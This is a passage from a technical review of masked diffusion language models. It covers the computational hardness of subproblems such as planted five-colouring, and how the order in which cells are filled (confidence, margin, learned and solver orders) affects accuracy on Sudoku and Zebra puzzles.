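
The upper threshold comes from belief propagation, which keeps a probability for each colour at each node and repeatedly updates it from the neighbours' probabilities. If every colour starts at 1/5 at every node, the updates change nothing. If one node's probability of being red is instead raised by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its neighbour's probability of being red falls by about $\varepsilon/4$, because ruling out one colour spreads the difference over the other four.

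A node with $D$ neighbours receives $D$ such nudges, and because they point up or down at random, they add up to about $\sqrt{D}$ times the size of one. Each round therefore multiplies the hint by $\sqrt{D}/4$, which is 1 at $D=16$. At an average degree of 14 the factor is 0.935, and about 3.5% of the hint is left after 50 rounds. At 18 the factor is 1.06, so even a tiny hint grows until it reveals the colouring. For $q$ colours the same calculation gives a threshold of $(q-1)^2$.

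Krzakala and Zdeborová also tried several other solvers, including simulated annealing, on planted graphs in the upper part of the hard range, but none found a colouring in reasonable time.

### What the hardness result covers

Kim and colleagues' theorem applies this to masking. At masking rates in a narrow range near 1, a fixed fraction of random masks hide every latent and leave just enough observations visible for the average degree to fall in the hard range. Assuming that problems in this hard range are computationally hard, no efficient algorithm or network of practical size can recover the latents as well as the visible tokens allow. The theorem covers a general family of constraints, including five-colouring.

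In that example, when every colour is hidden, the names of the colours are interchangeable, so the correct prediction for any single node is 1/5 for each colour, which a network can learn easily. Predicting a single token becomes hard only once a few nodes have visible colours and the network has to judge which other nodes share them. Such masks are typical at these masking rates, which leave eight to ten nodes with visible colours on average. The proof does not cover them because it requires all the colours to be hidden, which happens in fewer than one mask in 3,000. But knowing the colours of so few nodes among thousands would probably not make the rest much easier to find.

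A more serious problem is that the proof uses only the visible observations that are 1, which mark pairs with different colours. One pair in five has the same colour, so a node with 16 visible partners that must differ from it also has about four visible partners that match it. Linking matching nodes joins more than 95% of each colour group into a single cluster. A short program finds these clusters almost at once, so the five-colour example, taken literally, is easy.

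A small change to the data fixes this problem. If the observation is 1 for a random tenth of the differing pairs and 0 for every other pair, a 0 carries very little information, and the 1s form the same kind of graph as before. The definition allows random observations like these, so data that are easy to generate in one order can still contain subproblems that look intractable in another.

### Does the conjecture still stand?

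The hardness of the range between 13.23 and 16 is a conjecture. Kim and colleagues call it the 1RSB cavity prediction, after the method from the physics of glassy materials that produced it. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, so for now the evidence is indirect. Known algorithms fail in this range, and there are proofs that particular classes of algorithm must fail.

Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for the hard range. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) and *Sharp Low-Degree Thresholds for Planted-vs-Planted Testing* (2026) still treat the upper threshold as the point where efficient recovery is expected to stop. Both papers study the stochastic block model, in which the chance of an edge between two nodes depends on whether they belong to the same group. Planted colouring is the special case in which nodes in the same group are never connected.

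In *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, Ghandali (2026) simulated networks with up to 300,000 nodes. With five groups, there was again a range in which belief propagation kept the correct grouping if it started there, while every algorithm that started without information about it did no better than chance. Ghandali also combines earlier results into a theorem about low-degree polynomials, which are formulas that add up terms involving only a few edges each, such as counts of short paths and cycles. With five or more groups, there is a range below the threshold where these formulas do essentially no better than ignoring the graph, although an exhaustive search would succeed.

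Researchers often took the failure of low-degree polynomials as a sign that every efficient algorithm would fail, but two papers have weakened that inference. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted one general version of it, and Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refuted the standard version for polynomial-time algorithms. Mao constructed graphs with a hidden algebraic structure that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish at all from random graphs. An efficient algorithm can detect this structure by computing a matrix's rank, even after some of the edges have been replaced at random.

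This does not give an algorithm for colouring, which has no obvious algebraic structure of that kind. The proofs about low-degree polynomials also still hold for the methods they cover. So the conjecture about five-colouring has lost some theoretical support but has not been contradicted. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* suggests that decades of failed attempts to find better algorithms may be as good a reason as any to believe a problem is hard.

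In another example from Kim and colleagues, the latents are bits, and each observation shows whether the sum of a few of them is odd or even, with an occasional error. Recovering the bits is hard if the sparse parity assumption from cryptography holds. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) extended the range of error rates at which an efficient algorithm can distinguish such observations from random bits.

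With $n$ hidden bits and $n^2$ observations of five bits each, earlier methods worked for error rates below about $n^{-3/4}$, and the new one works below about $n^{-2/3}$. For a million bits, ignoring constants, that raises the limit from about 3 errors in 100,000 observations to 1 in 10,000. Recovering the bits themselves may take up to $n$ times as many observations. Kim and colleagues assume the problem is hard only when the error rate is large enough, so their example still holds if the rate stays above the range that the new algorithms cover. These algorithms also succeed where low-degree polynomial methods are predicted to fail, again by using algebra.

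A third example is based on whether a weighted sum of the hidden bits falls within a given band. Its hardness result covers only "stable" algorithms, whose output barely changes when the input changes slightly.

### Where trained networks make larger errors

To see whether real networks show a similar imbalance, Kim and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter masked model on sequences with 20 binary latents and 280 observations. Each observation shows whether three particular latents are "not all equal". They then hid 11 latents and 154 observations at random, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the model's log-probabilities with those of a near-perfect predictor. The errors were larger at the latent positions than at the observation positions, and the tendency was the same with other numbers of hidden tokens. (Decoding the easier positions first also helped on this task.)

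This experiment does not test intractability, however. Eleven hidden bits have only 2,048 possible settings, so a computer can try them all. The near-perfect predictor was the same network trained for 50,000 steps beyond the first 2,000, so if a subproblem were too hard for both versions, their predictions could agree and the measured error would be small. The result shows only that the network learns the latent positions more slowly.

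Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern at a larger scale in web text. They trained causal transformers to predict words in one fixed, randomly chosen order. With the same amount of compute, these models did worse than ordinary left-to-right models, and models trained on orders closer to left-to-right did better. Each model learned only one order, so the number of subproblems cannot explain the difference, and the subproblems in the random orders must be harder to learn.

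Masked models have to learn all the orders at once, yet they did not do much worse than the models with one random order. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a "blessing of task diversity", meaning that practice on some subproblems helps with others. Ye and colleagues make essentially the same argument.

### When the extra subproblems help

The two accounts are compatible because they describe different kinds of hard subproblem. In path-finding, the easier subproblems lead step by step to the hard one, which an efficient procedure can solve.

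Colouring starts out the same way. If a node's neighbours visibly have four different colours, the node must have the fifth, and a network can learn this elimination. But when almost every colour is hidden and the average degree is in the hard range, learning the easier cases cannot lead to an efficient procedure, because none exists if the conjecture is right. In that case, more training would use up capacity and time without making the network predict these tokens well, and the token weight of Ye and colleagues would direct even more effort towards them.

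The masked loss averages over all fill-in orders, as *DUEL* (2026) also describes, so unsolvable subproblems raise it even for a network that has learned the easy order perfectly. The loss is therefore a poor guide to how well the network would do in its best order.

None of these experiments measures how much capacity a model wastes on the hard subproblems. In the repaired colouring example, it might be very little. With 10,000 nodes, the hard range covers only about 0.2% of possible masking rates, so training would rarely sample from it, but random-order decoding passes through it every time it generates a sequence. A direct test would train two masked models on the same colouring data, one without masks from the hard range, and compare their accuracy on subproblems outside that range.

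Unlike these constructed examples, most of the Sudoku experiments never mask the clues, so every subproblem contains at least as much information as the original puzzle. Extra correct digits can in principle only help, so a cell is hardest to fill when all the other blanks are empty. A left-to-right model has to solve this case only for the first blank. Masked training adds it for all the other blanks, including those that a left-to-right model would reach near the end.

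On 3-SAT, both models have to solve the kind of problem that makes colouring hard. The constraints come before the variables' values in the sequence, so a left-to-right model also has to recover hidden values from constraints. It would have the easier task of predicting constraints from values only if the values came first. But the puzzles of Ye and colleagues have at most nine variables, and so at most 512 possible answers, while the hardness conjectures concern problems that grow without limit.

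For a 9×9 Sudoku, the practical limit is how much a network can compute in one pass. A search program can solve any proper puzzle, but a network with a few layers may be unable to carry out the long chain of eliminations needed to fill in a certain cell first. Once the neighbouring cells are filled in, the same cell may need only one elimination.

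## How the choice of the next cell changes Sudoku accuracy

A decoding program can keep each prediction easy by filling the cells in a good order. The example puzzle from Ye and colleagues has 46 blanks, 13 of which start with only one candidate. Filling those 13 leaves 12 more cells with a single candidate, and the next three rounds fill 15, 5 and 1. The grid below shows the round in which each blank is filled, with a dot for each clue.

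```
3 . 3 | 2 . 2 | 3 . 1
. . 1 | . 1 . | . 1 .
3 1 . | 4 4 5 | 2 . .
------+-------+------
. . 3 | 1 2 . | . 1 2
1 2 1 | . . . | 2 . .
. 2 4 | 1 . . | 3 1 3
------+-------+------
3 1 . | 3 . . | 2 2 .
3 . 2 | 3 4 1 | . . 3
. 3 . | . 3 4 | 3 2 .
```

A program that picks its first cell at random has a 72% chance of picking one from a later round. The network can still get that cell right, but it has to do the work of several rounds in one pass. If it gets the cell wrong, it makes every later prediction from a grid that contains the mistake.

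### Rules for choosing a cell

*Random-order decoding* picks a cell at random, without using the network's probabilities. The confidence rule picks the cell whose most probable digit has the highest probability. The *margin rule*, which Kim and colleagues proposed, picks the cell with the largest gap between the probabilities of its two most probable digits. None of the three affects how the program then chooses the digit.

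The two probability-based rules can disagree:

| Cell | Most probable digit | Second most probable digit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The confidence rule fills A, because 0.48 is more than 0.45. The margin rule fills B, because 0.35 is more than 0.01. Kim and colleagues argue that the confidence rule is misleading for cells like A, where two digits have almost equal probabilities.

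If the probabilities are accurate, however, the top digit is wrong 52% of the time in A and 55% of the time in B, so A is the slightly safer cell to fill. The margin rule reduces mistakes at the current step only if the top digit in cells like A is wrong more often than its probability implies. Cells like B should also be uncommon. Since B's second-highest probability is 0.10, the remaining 0.45 has to be spread over at least five more digits, so B has at least seven possible digits. In the example puzzle, no cell has more than four candidates even at the start.

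The rules also make nearly equivalent choices whenever the network is almost certain of some cell. If the highest top probability of any cell is 0.99, that cell's margin is at least 0.98. The margin rule then picks a cell with a margin of at least 0.98, so the top probability of the cell it picks is also at least 0.98. The rules can therefore differ greatly in accuracy only if the network is sometimes unsure of every cell.

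### One network, three orders

Kim and colleagues compared the rules for choosing the next cell on Shah and colleagues' Sudokus, on the harder Sudokus that Shah and colleagues had dropped because their solver could not solve them, and on Zebra puzzles. The masked models have 6 million parameters for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra. The left-to-right models have 42 million, and one version was trained on solutions written in solver order, the order in which a rule-based solver fills the cells.

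| Model | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, without solver order | 9.73% | not reported | 80.31% |
| Left-to-right, with solver order | 87.18% | 32.57% | 91.17% |
| Masked, random order | 6.88% | 3.62% | 76.9% |
| Masked, confidence rule | 18.51% | 9.44% | 98.5% |
| Masked, margin rule | 89.49% | 49.88% | 98.3% |

On both Sudoku and Zebra, the masked model scores slightly below the left-to-right model trained without solver order when it fills cells in random order. Its whole advantage over that model therefore comes from the order it fills them in. Training still matters indirectly, because the program uses the network's probabilities to find the easy cells. Order helps the left-to-right model almost as much, raising its Sudoku accuracy by 77 points when its training data follows the solver.

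In the Sudoku experiments of Sakurai and colleagues, by contrast, the masked model was far ahead even when it filled the cells in random order. Puzzle difficulty probably explains much of the difference. When most blanks need only a short deduction, a network can fill them correctly in any order. Consistent with this, their model's random-order accuracy fell steeply on puzzles with fewer clues.

On the harder Sudokus, the masked model with the margin rule loses about 40 points of accuracy, and the left-to-right model with solver order loses about 55. Kim and colleagues think the masked model loses less because it trained on many more subproblems. Another possible reason is that the left-to-right model learned to imitate complete solver orders, which don't exist for these puzzles because the solver never finishes them, whereas the margin rule only needs to rank the cells that are still empty.

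Decoding by certainty also helps on the not-all-equal task, where each observation is 1 unless its three bits are all equal. Kim and colleagues checked the observations in sequences that the masked model generated. With 25 bits and 275 observations, random-order decoding got 78.06% of the observations right, and decoding by certainty got 93.76%. With 100 bits and 200 observations, the scores were 62.84% and 88.91%.

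Three random bits have a 75% chance of not all being equal, so always writing 1 would score 75%. Random-order decoding can score lower if it samples its tokens from the predicted probabilities. A program that ignored the bits and wrote 1 with probability 3/4 would be right 62.5% of the time, since $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$. Random-order decoding scores almost exactly this with 100 bits, which suggests that it makes hardly any use of the constraints there.

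Decoding by certainty evidently improves the result on this task without reproducing the order that generated the data, in which the bits come first. Before any token is visible, each bit is 1 with probability 1/2 and each observation is 1 with probability 3/4, so a program that picks the most certain token should start with an observation. The confidence and margin rules always choose the same position here because each token has only two possible values.

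### Does the choice between confidence and margin matter?

With the confidence rule, Ye and colleagues' masked model solved all of its test puzzles, while Kim and colleagues' model, which has the same number of parameters, solved 18.51% of its test puzzles. Kim and colleagues infer that Ye and colleagues' puzzles are much easier.

Gupta, Satwik and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used the method of Ye and colleagues to train a 6-million-parameter network on a different Sudoku collection. With confidence-based decoding, the network solved 63.07% of 18,000 hard test puzzles. The method does not solve Sudokus of every difficulty, so its perfect score elsewhere must depend partly on the test set.

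But the confidence rule worked well in a later experiment on the same collection of puzzles that Kim and colleagues used, so the 18.51% is a poor measure of how much harder those puzzles are. In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary masked model as a baseline and tested it on 10,000 puzzles. They repeated this ten times and varied the number of cells filled per step.

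| Cells per step | Random order | Confidence rule | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.13% | 94.31% | 94.29% |
| 2 | 9.43% | 93.58% | 93.54% |
| 4 | 7.28% | 91.63% | 91.51% |
| 8 | 4.12% | 85.17% | 84.98% |
| 16 | 1.08% | 61.58% | 61.36% |
| 32 | 0.08% | 18.01% | 17.73% |

Both rules again score far higher than random order, but the 71-point gap between them does not recur. They stay within 0.3 points of each other in every row, even when the model fills several cells at once.

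The network of Zheng and colleagues is larger, with about 14 million parameters, estimated from its dimensions. Size alone is unlikely to explain the result, because *Stop Training for the Worst* (Kim, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.1% on the same collection with 6.8 million parameters. It used the confidence rule and filled two cells per step, but it also changed how the training masks are chosen.

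In other experiments, the confidence rule does about as well as the margin rule or better. *Scheduling Thoughts*, which uses a network of about a billion parameters, reports 82.0% for confidence and 80.0% for margin. In *Where-to-Unmask*, Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two large masked language models on Sudoku. On LLaDA-8B, confidence scored 10.5% and margin 11.0%, while on Dream-7B, confidence scored 21.0% and margin 11.0%.

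The margin rule's large advantage looks specific to the networks or decoding settings of Kim and colleagues. They attribute it to cells where competing digits have similar probabilities, which they say are common in Sudoku. Such cells should have affected Zheng and colleagues' networks too, unless those networks nearly always gave a digit in some other cell a probability close to 1. Recording the highest probability at each step in both experiments would help settle this.

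Across the ten repeats, random-order scores had a standard deviation of 4.75 points when the model filled one cell per step. That is larger than the 2.85-point gap between the masked model (6.88%) and the left-to-right model (9.73%) in the original comparison, so it is safer to conclude that the masked model has no clear advantage in random order than that it is worse.

Zheng and colleagues sampled digits from the predicted probabilities in the random-order runs but took the most probable digit in the other runs, which may exaggerate the effect of order. Asano and colleagues avoided this problem by always writing the most probable digit, one cell at a time. Both their models still solved 0% of the Sudokus in random order. They also solved 0% from left to right, even though they are bidirectional networks with masked training.

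The order in which cells are filled mostly affects how many puzzles fail, with little effect on the number of wrong cells in each failed puzzle. Zheng and colleagues found an average of 20.14 wrong cells per puzzle with random order and 1.23 with the confidence rule, counting solved puzzles as zero. Dividing by the share of failed puzzles gives about 23 wrong cells per failure with random order and about 22 with the confidence rule. A failed grid typically has many wrong digits with either order, as one would expect if an early mistake leads to others.

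### Learning which cell to fill

The confidence rule's choice depends only on the current step. Suppose the network is 95% likely to fill cell X correctly and 90% likely to fill cell Y correctly, but it then completes the rest of the grid correctly 50% of the time after X and 80% of the time after Y. The confidence rule picks X, so the network solves the puzzle with probability $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$. Starting with Y would raise that probability to $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

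*Scheduling Thoughts* trains a small additional network, called an order policy, to avoid this. The masked model's weights stay fixed. For a solved puzzle $x$ and an order $\sigma$ that fills the cells $i_1,\dots,i_n$, the policy's reward is

$$R(x,\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_{i_t}\mid c, x_{i_1},\dots,x_{i_{t-1}}),$$

where $c$ stands for the clues. This is the logarithm of the probability that the masked model writes the whole solution correctly in that order. In the example, the order starting with X gets $\log 0.475=-0.74$ and the order starting with Y gets $\log 0.72=-0.33$. With a perfect masked model, every order would have the same reward, by the chain rule, so the policy can only exploit the model's errors.

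During training, the policy samples several orders for filling the cells of the same puzzle, and a reinforcement learning method makes the orders with above-average rewards more likely. The solution is needed only to calculate the reward. At test time, the policy's only input is the partly filled grid.

The researchers fine-tuned the masked model on a million Sudokus, then trained the policy on 1,000 of them. They compared the policy with the usual rules, an entropy rule that favours cells whose probability is concentrated on few digits, and the solver order of Shah and colleagues, which they call the human order.

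| Order | Puzzle accuracy | Cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.7% | 89.80% |
| Confidence rule | 82.0% | 98.56% |
| Margin rule | 80.0% | 98.38% |
| Entropy rule | 81.0% | 98.53% |
| Solver order | 76.6% | 96.18% |
| Learned order | 91.8% | 99.21% |

Replacing the confidence rule with the learned order cuts the share of unsolved puzzles from 18.0% to 8.2% without changing the masked model. The model can evidently solve many of the puzzles on which the confidence rule fails. Random order already solves 62.7% of puzzles here, so the choice of cell matters less than in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, but the learned order still solves 29 percentage points more than random order.

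The solver order gives lower accuracy than the confidence rule. The solver order helps only if the network can make the deductions it requires. A solver may next fill a cell that requires comparing candidates across several rows and boxes, even when the network could predict another cell more reliably.

Further training can remove this disadvantage. After fine-tuning along the solver order, the masked model solved 97.8% of puzzles in that order. Fine-tuning along the learned order gave 97.5% in the learned order. So the solver order is not inherently worse, and the original model had too little training on it. Some of the improvement may also come from the additional training itself, and there was no control model with the same amount of extra training on random masks to test this.

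### An order that uses the answer

To find out how much a better order could achieve, Asano and colleagues built an oracle that has access to the solution. At each step, it calculates a score for every empty cell $i$:

$$s_i = p_i(\text{correct digit}) - \max_{\text{wrong digits } v} p_i(v).$$

The program picks the cell with the highest score and fills it with the network's most probable digit, never with a digit copied from the solution. If the score is positive, that digit is correct, so the oracle makes a mistake only when the network's most probable digit is wrong in every empty cell.

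Both language models solved 99.5% of the Sudokus with this order, though they had failed most of the same puzzles with the confidence and margin rules. So for nearly every puzzle, there is an order in which each model makes no mistakes.

However, the oracle makes the network look better than it is, because its choice of cell can reveal information about the answer. Suppose ten cells have two candidates each, and the network's top digit for each cell is no better than a coin flip. At least one of the ten digits is right with probability $1-2^{-10}$, or 99.9%, and the oracle picks a cell where the digit is right. The network then has another correct digit to work from, although a program without the solution could not have identified which guesses were correct.

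Asano and colleagues trained a planner to imitate the oracle using only the partly filled grid. The planner, which had its own 8-billion-parameter network, chose the cells in the first half of decoding, and the margin rule chose the rest. This combination solved 8.5% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 11.0% for the margin rule alone. When the planner chose every cell, it solved 4.5%. The same method raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 60.5% to 70.5%, so the planner can learn something useful from the oracle on other tasks.

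The lucky guesses are one plausible reason for the failure on Sudoku, since nothing in the grid predicts which guesses will be right. The order policy in *Scheduling Thoughts* also depended on solutions during training, but it learned from rewards averaged over many orders and started from a much more accurate Sudoku model.

The oracle experiments are more informative about when order matters. Asano and colleagues replaced the oracle with another rule for one tenth of the steps at a time. On most tasks, replacing the early steps did the most damage. On Sudoku with LLaDA, random choices in the early steps clearly lowered accuracy, but using the margin rule in those steps did little harm. Following the oracle for about the first half of decoding and then switching to the margin rule kept most of the benefit across the tasks, so an ordinary rule can usually finish once enough correct tokens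 are in place.

### Training on rounds of deduction

Gupta and colleagues give the network information about order during training by labeling each blank cell according to the round in which simple deductions settle it, much like the numbers in the grid above. The six levels run from 5 for cells that follow directly from the clues to 0 for cells that need six or more rounds or that the rules never settle. If the rule is to fill any cell that has only one candidate, the example puzzle has 13 cells at level 5, 12 at level 4, 15 at level 3, five at level 2, one at level 1 and none at level 0.

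The training masks depend on these levels. Cells from early rounds stay visible for longer as the masking rate rises, so the easy cells are more often filled in when the network predicts the hard ones. The network also learns to predict the level of every hidden cell. At test time, it receives only the clues and makes two passes per step. The first pass predicts the levels, and the program uses them to choose which cells to fill, with cells from early rounds more likely to be chosen. The second pass predicts the digits, given the levels of the chosen cells.

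With 6 million parameters, this model solved 71.69% of the hard test puzzles, compared with 63.07% for Ye and colleagues' method. With 25 million parameters, it solved 88%, compared with 83% for an ordinary masked model, when both models chose the most probable digits. It improved most on the level-0 cells.

These gains come partly from changes other than the decoding order. The new model also trains on different masks, gets additional labels from a solver and uses more computation at each step. But Gupta and colleagues found signs that order contributed. They looked at 287 puzzles that their larger model solved and the ordinary one did not, with three random seeds. In 45.6% of these, the ordinary model was too early in filling a cell that requires search, while the new model filled that cell only after it had fewer candidates.

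### How closely the orders follow human deduction

Ordinary masked training includes no information about solving strategies, yet the confidence rule produces an order that partly resembles a solver's. *Scheduling Thoughts* measures the resemblance with a version of Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the order of pairs of cells:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

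The value is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The version used here ignores the order of moves that are equivalent in the solver's strategy, since a person could make them in any order.

Over 2,000 puzzles, the average agreement with the solver's order is −0.002 for random order, 0.514 for the confidence rule and 0.516 for the margin rule. A value of 0.514 means that about three quarters of the pairs are in the solver's order. The confidence rule's value is positive in nearly every puzzle, so the agreement is not limited to a few easy ones. The two rules' nearly identical averages are consistent with their similar accuracy in the same experiment.

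At least one of the figures reported for the learned order must be wrong. Its reported average is 0.735, which would make it the closest to the solver, but its value is reported as above 0 in only 59% of puzzles. With the other 41% at or below 0, the average cannot exceed 0.59. It is therefore unclear whether the learned order is closer to human deduction than the confidence rule is.

In the one puzzle that *Scheduling Thoughts* shows in detail, the learned order starts with a cell that has only one candidate and leaves the more ambiguous regions for later, as many people do. But before the additional training, the solver order solved fewer puzzles than the confidence rule, so agreement with the solver does not guarantee accuracy.

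The network learns to prefer easy cells early in training, before it can fill every cell correctly. Kim, Geuter and colleagues recorded the order in which the confidence rule would fill 100 fixed puzzles at different points in training, entering the correct digit after each choice. The order was uninformative at first but soon came close to that of the fully trained network. On average, cells ended up being filled within about half a step of their position in the final order.

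The order in which a model fills in positions depends heavily on the type of data. On GSM8K, Asano and colleagues found that the margin rule filled in the text almost from left to right, while the oracle jumped ahead more often. In text, the words next to visible text are usually the easiest to predict. In Sudoku, the easiest cell can be anywhere in the grid and varies from puzzle to puzzle.

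## Left-to-right models trained on a solver's order, and what they represent

Shah and colleagues wrote each Sudoku cell as three tokens (row, column and digit), so left-to-right models can fill the cells in any order. They trained these models on the order in which their solver program fills each puzzle.

Each training sequence lists the clues first and then the blanks, and the loss covers only the blanks. The network learns which cell to fill next from the row and column tokens, and what to put there from the digit token. The data does not include the solver's eliminations, so even when the solver needs several strategies to settle a cell, the training example contains only the resulting digit.

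### Turning a search into short steps

A 4×4 puzzle, with the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes, is enough to show what the order changes:

```
puzzle        solution

. . | 3 4     1 2 | 3 4
3 4 | 1 .     3 4 | 1 2
----+----     ----+----
. 3 | 4 .     2 3 | 4 1
4 . | . 3     4 1 | 2 3
```

A model that writes the answer row by row starts with the top-left corner. The corner's row, column and box contain only 3s and 4s, so it could be 1 or 2, and settling it takes a chain of deductions through other blanks. A solver might fill the blanks in this order instead:

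| Cell | Digit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| row 2, column 4 | 2 | the row has 1, 3 and 4 |
| row 4, column 3 | 2 | the column has 1, 3 and 4 |
| row 3, column 4 | 1 | the column has 2, 3 and 4 |
| row 4, column 2 | 1 | the row has 2, 3 and 4 |
| row 1, column 2 | 2 | the column has 1, 3 and 4 |
| row 3, column 1 | 2 | the row has 1, 3 and 4 |
| row 1, column 1 | 1 | the row has 2, 3 and 4 |

Every step now needs only one row or column. The two training examples contain the same seven triples:

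```
row by row:     111  122  242  312  341  421  432
solver order:   242  432  341  421  122  312  111
```

In the row-by-row version, only the corner is hard to predict, because each later blank takes one step once the corner is filled in. Teacher forcing supplies the correct corner, so predicting the other six cells doesn't train the network on the long chain of steps needed to find it. The corner plays the same role as the deciding token in the star graph, and a 9×9 grid can have many such cells.

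### Fixed, random and solver order

Shah and colleagues trained the same 42-million-parameter network on 1.8 million puzzles with each of three orders.

| Order in training | Cell accuracy | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Row by row | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Solver order | 94.23% | 87.18% |

All three networks use causal attention and the ordinary next-token loss, so neither prevents a model from solving most of these Sudokus. Changing the order of cells in the training data is enough to bring a left-to-right model close to the best masked model of Kim and colleagues. But the solver also provides supervision that ordinary masked training lacks, by marking which cell is ready to fill at every step.

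The earlier Sudoku comparisons did not test any-order training with causal attention, and the random-order run also comes close to doing so. The masked loss averages over all orders, so predicting the digit tokens in this run involves the same kinds of subproblem as masked training. Yet this run solved only about 1% of puzzles, while the masked network of Kim and colleagues, with a seventh of the parameters, solved 6.88% in random order.

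A better order at test time hardly helped the random-order network. Shah and colleagues let the solver choose each cell and had the network predict only the digit, which raised cell accuracy by about three points, to 54.57%. *Scheduling Thoughts* made a masked model follow the solver order without training it on that order, and the model got 96.18% of cells right. That model has about a billion parameters, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that any-order training works much better with bidirectional attention. Training time may also help explain the gap, since the causal any-order network of Xue and colleagues learned slowly on web text too.

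Shah and colleagues suggest that the random-order network failed to learn the easy deductions because so much of its training was on hard ones. The network trained in solver order does not have this problem. It got 94.23% of digits right when it chose the cells itself and 99.02% when the solver chose them, so most of its errors when choosing for itself come from picking a cell too early.

The Zebra results show the same pattern. Training on the solver's order gave 91.17% puzzle accuracy, compared with 79.36% for a fixed order and almost zero for a random order. Shah and colleagues attribute the fixed order's high score to the many small puzzles in the test set.

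### Choosing the wrong cell

With the three-token format, the network must choose a cell before it predicts the digit. Beam search can partly correct a bad choice because it keeps several of the most probable partial answers instead of one.

Suppose the network gives cell A a probability of 0.5 of coming next and cell B 0.4, but gives its best digit a probability of 0.5 in A and 0.99 in B. Ordinary decoding picks A, while beam search picks B because $0.4 \times 0.99 = 0.396$ is greater than $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The confidence rule makes this kind of comparison directly, since a masked network predicts digits for all the blanks before the program picks a cell.

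Keeping three partial answers raised puzzle accuracy from 87.18% to 91.36%, and keeping five raised it to 94.21%, cutting failures by more than half. On Zebra puzzles, where choosing the next entry may be less of a problem, keeping five added less than one percentage point.

In the failures that Shah and colleagues show, the network makes its first mistake in a hard cell while an easier one is still empty. It misses easy cells more often when their value follows from the box than when it follows from the row or column. This may be because the input gives each cell's row and column but not its box.

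Accuracy also falls with difficulty. The network solves nearly all the easiest puzzles but only about half of those with difficulty ratings between 3 and 3.5. (The ratings depend on how much guessing a separate solver needs.)

The solver-ordered model solved 94.76% of 18,000 puzzles from Palm and colleagues, or 95.43% with beam search. Palm and colleagues' own network, which unlike the solver-ordered model was designed around the rules of Sudoku, solved 96.6%. The best masked model from Gupta and colleagues solved 88% of 18,000 test puzzles from the same collection. If both test sets are the same, the solver-ordered left-to-right model did better than the masked models on these puzzles. However, it is also larger, with 42 million parameters against 25 million, and was trained on different puzzles.

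### Does solver order help other kinds of training?

Solver order also helps models that do not learn by imitating solved puzzles. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues, 2026) studies generative flow networks, which build objects step by step and learn from a score instead of examples. For Sudoku, the score falls as more digits repeat in the rows, columns and boxes of the finished grid.

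They made the puzzles easier by filling in 10% or 30% of the blanks beforehand. In the 30% version, at training step 901, the network got 98.60% of digits right when a solver chose the order of the cells, 96.46% when it went row by row, and 96.70% when it used a fixed random order. Solver order cut the errors by more than half at that stage, but each order had only one run in this version, so the evidence is thin. The solver also chose the order at test time, as in Shah and colleagues' hint experiment.

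A simpler task isolates the effect of order better. Each sequence starts with seven random symbols, followed by 23 more that are usually the sum of two of the first seven, with wraparound. In the natural order, every later symbol is a simple addition. All ten networks trained in this order learned the task, in 8,575 steps on average. Seven of ten runs succeeded after three swaps between the front and back symbols, and only one did after seven swaps.

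When the order changed at random from one example to the next, no run succeeded within 100,000 steps. Shah and colleagues also found that random order was the worst of the three. A network that sees one fixed order, even a poor one, can concentrate on a much smaller set of subproblems.

Gritsaev and colleagues also tried to learn the order. On the sums, four of five runs succeeded, and the learned orders tended to produce the first seven symbols early. On Sudoku, the learned order settled into filling one box after another and brought no speed-up. The same network was substantially more accurate when it used the confidence rule at test time, so it had learned to predict digits better than to choose cells.

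### Learning the order without a solver

*Reinforced Context Order Recovery for Adaptive Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhong and Wang, 2025) had more success on Sudoku. Its method trains a token predictor and an order policy together. The policy picks an empty position, and the predictor learns to predict the token there. The policy receives a reward if the predictor gave the correct token a probability above a set threshold. The policy learns to estimate the reward that will follow from choosing each empty position.

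The method of Ma and colleagues needs solved puzzles but no solver. The order policy in *Scheduling Thoughts* also learns from the predictor's probabilities, but it adapts to a masked model whose weights are already fixed. Ma and colleagues instead train the predictor on the orders that the policy chooses, so its training covers the subproblems that arise when it generates an answer.

| Model | Sudoku | Zebra |
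|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, solver order | 87.18% | 91.17% |
| Order policy of Ma and colleagues | 90.17% | 99.05% |

Ma and colleagues think the policy may do better because it gets a signal about every empty cell, while a solver order marks only one next cell. Their network also differs from the solver-ordered one in that it uses bidirectional attention for the clues, causal attention only for the answer, and extra computation to choose the order. The solver-order scores are those Shah and colleagues originally reported. Training the new network on solver order would show how much of the three-point gain on Sudoku comes from the learned order.

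Another of their tasks tests whether a good order at test time is enough. Each answer token depends on all the answer tokens after it, so the answer is easier to generate from last token to first. The learned order reached 98.7%, compared with 1.7% for an ordinary left-to-right model and 17.4% for a masked model that filled in the positions it was most certain about first.

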